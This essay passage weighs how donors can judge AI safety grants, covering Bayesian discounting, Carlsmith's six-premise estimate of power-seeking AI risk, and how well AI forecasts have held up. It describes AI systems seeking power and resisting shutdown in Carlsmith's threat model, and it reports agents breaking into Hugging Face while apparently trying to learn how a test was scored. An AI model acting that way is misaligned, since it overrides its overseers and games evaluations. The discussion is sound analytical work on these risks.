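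Karnofsky made error proportional to the claim because this keeps the chance that a charity is no better than average at 16%, whatever the size of the claim. He thought this was realistic for back-of-the-envelope estimates, since an astonishing result is a good reason to suspect a mistake. He wrote that if he had calculated that nets save a life for a hundredth of a cent, he would have assumed he had done something wrong.

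However, the normal model treats errors in both directions as equally likely, so the more good a charity might do, the more harm the model also allows for. That makes little sense for tracking asteroids, which would probably either help enormously or do nothing. A log-normal model avoids this problem but changes how the adjustment is calculated.

### A log-normal example

We can measure the good a donation does as a multiple of what a typical donation achieves, and express both the prior and the error in powers of ten. The prior has a mean of 0, or a multiple of 1, and a spread of 1, so about two-thirds of donations do between a tenth and ten times the typical amount of good.

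Suppose a speculative project is estimated at 10,000, or 4 in powers of ten, with an error of 2, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a hundred either way. Amodei's formula gives an adjusted mean of 0.8 on the same scale. The remaining variance, 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), is also 0.8.

Converting this back to a multiple requires some care. Raising 10 to the power 0.8 gives about 6, but that is the median, and the average is much higher because a few very good outcomes pull it up. Guy Srinivasan, commenting on GiveWell's blog, noticed that Amodei's write-up mixed up the two. To get the average, one adds 1.15 times the remaining variance before converting:

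10^(0.8 + 1.15 × 0.8) ≈ 53

A well-measured project with a claim of only 100 and an error of 0.3 has an adjusted average of about 85, so it beats the speculative one even though its claim is a hundred times smaller. This is the kind of reversal that Karnofsky had in mind. But if the speculative claim rises to 1,000,000 and the error stays at 2, the adjusted average becomes 132 and the speculative project wins:

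| Claim | Error, in powers of ten | Median after adjustment | Average after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 68 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 16 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1.5 | 19 |

With an error of 2, a speculative project beats the well-measured one if its claimed benefit is above about 110,000. A donor who chose a project with a claimed benefit of 1,000,000 would have only about a one in five chance of doing more good than the well-measured project's 85, but the rare successes would be large enough to make up for the failures. If the error grows with the claim, as in the bottom row, the well-measured project is again the better choice.

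Discounting is therefore necessary, because these claims differ very widely in reliability. But it does not always favor the same kind of project. Which kind does better depends on how wide the prior is, how much probability it gives to extreme successes, and whether the error in an estimate grows with the size of the claim.

### What each side infers for AI

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply to Karnofsky funded by the AI alignment nonprofit MIRI, Steven Kaas made the case for AI safety. He started from Anna Salamon's estimate that research on AI risk saves eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. By his figures, international aid saves one life for about $1,000. If Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless, AI risk research still saves more expected lives per dollar than aid unless the chance that the estimate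 is right is below roughly 1 in 10,000. Kaas thought donors would need a good reason to be that sceptical.

This argument applies the same discount however large the claim is, which is what Karnofsky objected to. Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar is also the kind of rough calculation he distrusted. Treating it as either right or worthless ignores the more likely possibility that AI research does some good, but much less than that figure implies.

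Kaas has a better argument about the shape of the prior. Karnofsky had suggested that his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior in which the chance of a large impact falls faster than the impact grows. To test this, Kaas considered a prior in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger benefit is 100 times as great and 1,000 times as rare, so a donor needs evidence only about ten times as strong to make up the difference. The one-in-a-million odds also overstate the difficulty of finding such a charity, because most of the million aren't trying to have such a large effect, and a donor can rule them out at a glance.

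Karnofsky replied that he had only ever thought the adjustment ruled out existential risk charities that relied on the size of the stakes and offered no strong case for their own impact. He also pointed out that ordinary charity may have large effects on the distant future, since people whose lives it saves go on to help others. That would narrow the gap between aid and AI work, although nobody has measured these effects for either. His later support for AI safety grants was consistent with his 2011 argument, because by then he had come to think the case for them was stronger.

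Amodei doubted at the time that his formula could settle such questions. In the comments on GiveWell's post, he wrote that he had meant it to show why rough estimates mislead, and that it was much harder to use for precise calculations. He didn't expect to ever face a real choice between a charity working on existential risk and one fighting poverty, because most future threats were still too poorly understood for anyone to act on. He and Anthropic's other founders have since pledged most of their shares to charity, so they now face that choice on a very large scale.

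Donors can't rely on the formula alone to choose between projects, because nobody has measured its main inputs, the prior and the error in the estimate, for AI safety. For deworming, GiveWell could build its prior from research on health and schooling, and it had a trial with known sources of error. For an AI grant, a donor has to guess whether the estimate is off by a factor of a hundred or a million, and in the log-normal example that guess alone determined which project ranked higher.

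Comparing one AI grant with another is easier. If both aim to prevent the same catastrophe, the number of lives at stake multiplies both estimates equally, so it cancels out. The donor then has to adjust only the estimates of how much each grant lowers the risk, and can draw on the success rate of similar research projects to set the prior.

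## Arguments and probability estimates in place of trials

A donor who wants to estimate how much an AI grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe first needs a rough estimate of that chance. There are no trials or death records to calculate it from, so researchers describe how a disaster could happen, divide the scenario into steps and judge how likely each step is.

### Six premises and a 5% risk

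One of the most detailed attempts came from Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the fear that AI systems might take power from humanity. He starts from the control that intelligence has given humans over their surroundings, and thinks that building agents much more intelligent than people would be dangerous. Some writers compare our position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species, a comparison Carlsmith finds suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

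He argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans ahead and understands the world would have a reason to acquire money or influence, and to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had asked it to. Leaked radiation is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it.

Carlsmith turned this into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability. The last two columns show what happens to the total if one probability changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same:

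| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
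| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole story:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

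No single change in the table matters much, but the changes compound. Raising every probability by ten points (and the last one to 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten gives 1.6%. Two people who each differ modestly from Carlsmith on every premise could therefore reach risk estimates that differ eightfold. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%.

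Progress in AI since 2021 bears mostly on the top two rows. Someone who now treats both as certain and otherwise agrees with Carlsmith gets a risk of about 10%.

None of the six premises is about what a donation can do. Carlsmith deliberately did not assess which measures would reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other problems.

### Can steps like these be trusted?

Listing premises lets people see where they disagree and look for evidence on that point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto narrower claims, some of them testable, such as whether AI systems can distinguish being in training from being in use.

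Events can also change the probability assigned to a premise. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this changed the mind of someone who had doubted that a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years. The incident is evidence that agents can act against their developers' wishes. But the damage was far less than $1 trillion, and METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how a test was scored. If the incident raised the fourth probability in the table from 65% to 75%, the total would rise by less than one percentage point.

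The method has its own biases. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Six steps at 80% give 26%, and twelve give 7%. Carlsmith notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People also find it hard to imagine fully believing the earlier premises. After AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, a complete loss of control might seem much more likely than it does today. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treated his 5% as a lower bound. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises and again got about 5%, but this is weak evidence because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

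In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates allows for uncertainty in each step and reaches a lower best estimate of 1.6%, and thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates reasons that averages mislead when a probability could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, yet there is an even chance that the risk is only 0.1%. A donor who wants the highest expected value should still use the 5%, because protection would do the most good if the risk is 10%.

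### Most good ideas disappoint

Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) argued in 2013 that donors should be sceptical of unproven causes in general, mainly because many programmes that common sense says will work turn out not to when tested. The Even Start Family Literacy Program in the United States taught reading and encouraged parents to read with their children, but it had no measurable effect on literacy. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.41 per year of healthy life, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43.

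The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2020) gives a worse example. Charities spent millions of dollars on PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped water in African villages while children played on them. The PlayPumps turned out to be inferior to the hand pumps they replaced.

Hurford reasoned that if estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100 when researchers have data, estimates for causes without data are probably worse. He also pointed out that long plans fail easily, since ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 35% chance of all succeeding.

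Defenders of AI research replied that social programmes are the wrong comparison. They argued that changing how people behave is notoriously difficult, while mathematicians and scientists have often solved the problems they set themselves. They also pointed out that vaccination was unproven when Edward Jenner began working on it. The objection is fair, but Jenner is poor evidence of how often research succeeds, because people remember him for succeeding. The relevant success rate would also include the researchers whose ideas failed.

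After long discussions with critics, Hurford no longer thought that a cause had to pass a fixed threshold of evidence, or that his own money should go to malaria nets. He now argued that donors facing great uncertainty should pay to reduce it, and he planned to spend all his donations on finding out what works. He also regretted the word "unproven", because his real concern had been whether a project experimented and got quick feedback. He later ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

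Hurford's revised position is easier to defend than the original, because nobody can gather evidence about a new approach until someone funds it. It still sets a demanding standard. He warned that good opportunities to buy information are rare and that a grant doesn't produce knowledge just by keeping an organisation busy.

### No past cases, no theory, no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

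Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

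A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Using physics and data from nuclear tests, they can also work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates because asteroids are a purely physical system. The course of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable theory.

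A good forecasting record is limited evidence that someone estimates small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone with an excellent record could therefore be assigning 1% to one-in-a-million risks without anyone noticing. In one large tournament, estimates of AI extinction risk differed by a factor of at least 100 between the more worried experts and the less worried forecasters.

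Their conclusion applies to governments, which owe citizens an explanation when they restrict what people may do. They allow that forecasts may be useful to private decision makers, a group that includes donors. They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

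Another reader raised a problem that matters more for donors. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, so astronomers can estimate the danger if nobody acts and how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons. A probability of catastrophe therefore has to include a guess about how much of that work will happen anyway, and a donor who wants to know what a grant adds has to separate that guess from the rest of the estimate.

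The philosopher David Thorstad worked at Oxford on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is an important moral priority. He argues that the evidence offered for large claims about existential risk is thin. Parts of Carlsmith's report are open to this criticism. Carlsmith takes the 65% for the arrival of advanced AI from a forecast he doesn't defend in the report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the final 95%. He discusses at length how people might fail to correct a misbehaving system. This makes the danger easier to understand but may not provide much evidence of its size, and the 40% for a permanent loss of power is still his own judgement.

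Weak evidence that a risk is high isn't evidence that the risk is low. It leaves people close to what they already believed, which is why this dispute is so often about priors.

### Declining to give a number

Carlsmith answers those who refuse to estimate at all by saying that our actions express bets about the future anyway. One of Hurford's own examples, a hypothetical lottery ticket he found unappealing, illustrates this. The ticket costs $2 and might win $100, with unknown odds somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. It is worth its price on average if the odds are better than 1 in 50, so a person who turns it down is acting as if the odds were worse, or is willing to give up some expected money to avoid unknown odds.

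A donor who rejects an AI grant is in the same position. The rejection implies an upper limit on how much good the donor thinks the grant would do. It implies much less about how large the donor thinks the overall danger is, because someone can believe in a 10% risk and still expect this grant to achieve nothing. The decision depends on an estimate even if the donor never states one, though having to choose doesn't make that estimate reliable.

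Supporters of AI safety also point out that people accept many things without trials. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a joke review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reporting that they could find no randomized trial of parachutes. They suggested that anyone who demanded one should volunteer for it. In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues ran such a trial, randomly giving 23 volunteers either a parachute or an empty backpack and having them jump from aircraft parked on the ground. They found no difference in injuries between the two groups.

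The first joke shows that a trial can be unnecessary, and the second that a trial can have perfect internal validity and still be useless for the case that matters. Neither shows that AI safety work resembles a parachute. People have fallen from great heights without parachutes many times, so the outcome is known. The physics is well understood, and the benefit of a parachute is so large and immediate that no other explanation is plausible. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, or measured how much any safety measure would help prevent one.

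A better comparison is with inferences that combine a known mechanism with evidence from something similar. Estimates of asteroid risk work this way, as does part of the case for seasonal malaria medicine, where donors infer fewer deaths from the fall in severe malaria. Both require less extrapolation than the AI argument does. Doctors have seen many children die of severe malaria, while the step from today's misbehaving agents to a permanent loss of human control has no precedent.

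### One chain or many separate arguments

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky described two ways to handle an argument like Carlsmith's. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model and accepts whatever result it gives. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any that are very uncertain, however extreme their conclusions.

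His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then halves the vaccine charity's estimate for doubtful evidence and halves it again for doubts about the organisation. The space charity's estimate is cut by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn for various reasons, leaving 1/8,000 of the original. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily could be with enough future lives at stake.

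A cluster thinker treats the space charity's huge estimate as one point in its favour. The vaccine charity has more reliable points in its favour: a good estimate that is unlikely to be badly wrong, a stronger organisation, more support from experts and a better record for charities of its type. For a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts no more than a shaky one that it is 10 times better.

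Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions because one wrong probability can undermine a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for having one's body frozen after death from ten propositions, each estimated to be 50% to 80% likely. If the true probability of just one of them is 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked an unlikely condition, the argument fails. Carlsmith's six premises are open to the same kind of error. His estimate of the risk could also be too low if the premises leave out other routes to disaster.

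A donor using cluster thinking would treat Carlsmith's chain as one argument for concern about AI and weigh it alongside other evidence. Karnofsky counted expert opinion against AI safety work when he turned MIRI down in 2012, but by 2016 he no longer did. The misbehaviour of current AI agents favours the work, while Carlsmith's own suspicion that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong counts against it. The donor would also consider the record of the organisation asking for money and whether other funders would pay.

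Several arguments are much stronger than one only if they are independent. Suppose a donor starts with a 1% belief that the danger is serious, then hears five arguments, each twice as likely to come up if the danger is serious as if it isn't. If the arguments are independent, the belief rises to about 24%. If all five repeat one underlying idea, it rises to 2%. Carlsmith worried about this in his own case, because the people he discusses AI with most are friends and colleagues heavily selected for their concern about it. Ten worried researchers who have read the same books may provide little more evidence than one of them would.

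Outsiders can't easily check the weights used in cluster thinking, and a donor can use the method to dismiss any unwelcome argument without finding a flaw in it. Karnofsky admitted that cluster thinking is hard to describe, and he recommended sequence thinking for discussion and for discovering new ideas. He also wrote that the way to persuade a cluster thinker is to make the argument less uncertain.

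### When long-run effects could go either way

Trials show that malaria nets save lives, so nets have looked much safer to fund than AI grants. Greaves challenges this comparison in her work on what she calls cluelessness. A donation has effects long after any trial ends, and if those effects matter morally, trials have measured only a small part of what the donor cares about.

Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the movements of many other people, which changes which children they conceive and so alters history. These effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. But there is no reason to expect them to be better if one helps than if one doesn't, so they balance in an expected value calculation, and the benefit to the old lady decides the matter.

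Nets are harder because there are reasons on both sides, and they don't obviously balance. A child who survives may grow up and have children, which raises the future population. But families tend to have fewer children when child mortality falls, so the population might shrink instead. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it could affect economic growth, peace and the risk of extinction. Greaves argues that, even in expectation, these effects over thousands of generations probably outweigh the 60 or so years of life that the net saves, and she doesn't know whether they are good or bad. GiveWell has added more effects to its models over the years, including stillbirths and insecticide resistance. Greaves welcomes this but thinks it only slightly extends what we know.

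Suppose a donation has a measured benefit of 1 and a long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. If both long-run effects are equally likely, the expected value is 1. If the chance of the good one is 49.9%, the expected value is −1. No trial could detect a difference in probability that small, yet it changes whether the donation does good or harm in expectation. A donor who can say only that the chance is between 49% and 51%, and who acts only when an option is better across that whole range, has no reason to prefer the donation to doing nothing.

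One response is to make bold guesses about population and everything else, and calculate to the end of time. Greaves is deeply uncomfortable with this because so much would depend on guesswork. The philosopher Simon Friederich proposes using David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation to tell harmless cases from troubling ones. A cause is insensitive if its effect would still have followed in somewhat different circumstances. A net's protection against mosquitoes is fairly insensitive, while its effect on the population in 500 years depends on countless other things. The distinction helps explain why people feel more responsible for the first effect, but it doesn't show that the second matters less.

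Donors who care mainly about people alive now or in the next few decades can largely set the problem aside and still rely on the trial evidence. Trials are a much weaker guide for donors who give full weight to the distant future. According to Friederich, Greaves suggests that such donors focus on work aimed at the long term from the start. Preventing extinction is an obvious candidate, because its effect is permanent and good if future lives are worth living.

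That argument supports lowering the risk, but an AI grant might not lower it. Safety research could make AI products more useful and speed up their spread, and advice to governments could lead to bad rules. It can be uncertain whether even the first intended effect of an AI grant is good or bad, whereas with a bed net that uncertainty begins only after the child has survived.

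## The track record of AI forecasts

Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was accurate. But the people who make such forecasts have also predicted test scores, company revenues and mathematical discoveries, and many of those predictions can now be checked. They bear on the separate claims that AI would advance fast, that it would be dangerous, and that donors could reduce the danger.

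### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting mostly short-range political and economic questions. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general. From June to October they made forecasts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

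Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Nobody could wait for the answers to the distant questions, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. People who did well at this tended to be less worried. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting the views of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

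Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results: high scores on three standard tests of language models, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and AI experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

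Each of the four outcomes, taken alone, favours the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give a combined figure of about 65 to 1. But they were far from independent, because all four depended on language models improving quickly, so the right combined figure is probably closer to the ratio for a single outcome than to 65 to 1.

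Participants expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured, so participants did not underrate new technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

### Faster than most people expected

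The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, which excuses some of the error. But forecasters who had seen ChatGPT still underestimated the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Several of those predictions come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The panel consists of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

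Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

| Quantity or event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
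| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
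| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd predicted a higher FrontierMath score than most of the panel, but his prediction was still only about a third of the score AI reached. He says he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

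Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were close on some measures, too high on others and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding test and underestimated leading AI companies' annualised revenue, which they expected to be $16 billion and was $30.4 billion.

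The scenario *AI 2027*, which imagines AI automating its own development within a few years, predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated the largest AI company's earnings, putting them at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

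Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Progress has also been uneven across tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra finds that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. AI was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Most scored forecasts share this bias, so they probably overstate how fast AI is improving at messier work.

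The evidence for fast progress is still very strong, because it comes from many different measures and from people with no common stake in the answer. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027. That forecast hasn't been tested, and the new forecasts may be too fast even though earlier ones were too slow.

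### Matthews takes it back

In 2015, Dylan Matthews worried that effective altruism was drifting from poverty to speculative computer science. He withdrew the criticism in 2026, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving.

Matthews blames two habits of thought. First, he had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Karnofsky had interpreted the experts' silence in much the same way before 2013. Matthews now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had believed, or had less reason to try. Second, he was biased against anything that resembled futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart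 people required too much imagination.

Both habits are often useful. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. He has become slower to dismiss strange predictions, but he remains very sceptical that the economy could grow by 30% a year.

Matthews has also come to trust the people who worried about AI early on. Several he met at the 2015 conference went on to do influential work. Chris Olah helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. Matthews also praises the predictions that Cotra and Peter Wildeford (formerly Hurford) made for 2025.

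These are good reasons to believe the group understood where AI was heading. Matthews says that his mistake was dismissing AI's importance, and that the people he now trusts disagree with one another about its dangers. Their influence also doesn't show that they made AI safer.

### Did being right make things worse?

The blogger henryaj agrees in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Matthews misjudged the technology, but argues that the people who judged it correctly may have sped up the danger they feared. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models that could only continue a text into helpful assistants that companies could sell.

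People from the movement also helped work out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power. These predictions let companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training with less fear of wasting the money. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for one language model, though many colleagues doubted it would work. He later left to found Anthropic, which also builds frontier models.

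Those colleagues' doubts are the best evidence for henryaj's view, because they suggest OpenAI might otherwise have moved more slowly. But henryaj admits that nobody knows whether these advances would have happened anyway. Other companies had strong commercial reasons to find the same methods, so the movement may only have brought the advances forward. That could still do harm if it left less time for safety research.

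Amodei helped bring about the AI progress he expected, so his success shows that he understood what would work. It is weaker evidence that he can predict things outside a laboratory's control, such as how governments will react or whether a future system will escape its developers.

### Which forecasters people remember

If 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all six right. Anyone who hears only about that person will overestimate that person's skill. Matthews's examples could mislead readers in the same way, because he names people from the 2015 conference whose careers turned out to matter and says little about the rest.

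A forecasting track record depends as much on which predictions are counted as on whose they are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that records prominent predictions. It had settled five by September and counted one as a success. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions attract attention because they are extreme, so a list of them will make forecasters look overexcited.

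Tournaments and panels avoid much of this problem by recording everyone's forecasts before the results are in, so their evidence for fast progress deserves more weight than the website's tally or Matthews's list of people who were right. They still have a selection problem, because people choose whether to take part. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' greater worry about AI may partly reflect who signed up.

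### From fast progress to danger

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because accuracy feedback comes slowly and short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The results support this warning, as the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-run risks. Those questions covered climate, weapons and energy as well as AI, so accuracy on the AI questions alone might still be linked to views on AI risk.

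Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If worried and unworried people make similar predictions for 2025, the events of 2025 can't show which group is right about 2100.

Even the sceptics' reasoning implies that faster progress makes some danger more likely. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, under this assumption the estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, which the forecasts scored so far barely address.

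A donor who trusted the experts and the superforecasters equally in 2022 could have averaged their estimates and put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 7%. If the AI results lead the donor to trust the experts 2.5 times as much, the average rises to about 9%. Trusting only the experts would raise it to just 12%. For a donor who started by trusting both groups equally, whose record to trust therefore matters much less than how far a grant would lower the risk, which can be uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

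Epoch AI's survey is the closest thing to a scored forecast of danger. Respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. They thought increases for cyberattacks and for models acting autonomously were more likely than not, and both happened. Fast progress therefore came with dangerous abilities, at least in the developer's judgement. But the ratings measure what a model could help someone do, and actual harm also depends on who tries and what stops them.

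Better forecasting questions might narrow the dispute. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions meant to be informative about AI risk. Such a question is useful only if the two sides expect different answers and agree beforehand on how much each answer should change their views.

### Forecasting what a donation changes

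Ordinary forecasts don't address how a grant would change the risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The remaining challenges he lists include conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because only one of the two scenarios happens.

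Funders could still test conditional forecasts about smaller steps. If the mathematics institute chose its participants by lottery, its staff could predict how much a place would raise someone's chance of working on AI safety, and then score the prediction. A good score would show that they can judge the effect on careers, but not that they can judge the effect on the risk of a catastrophe.

In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when dividing an additional $10,000 among efforts against different existential risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to the size of the risk. When they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything, they put nuclear risk first.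 Nobody has scored these judgements, and they date from before the recent surge in AI safety funding.

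## Whether a single donation to AI safety is a Pascalian bet

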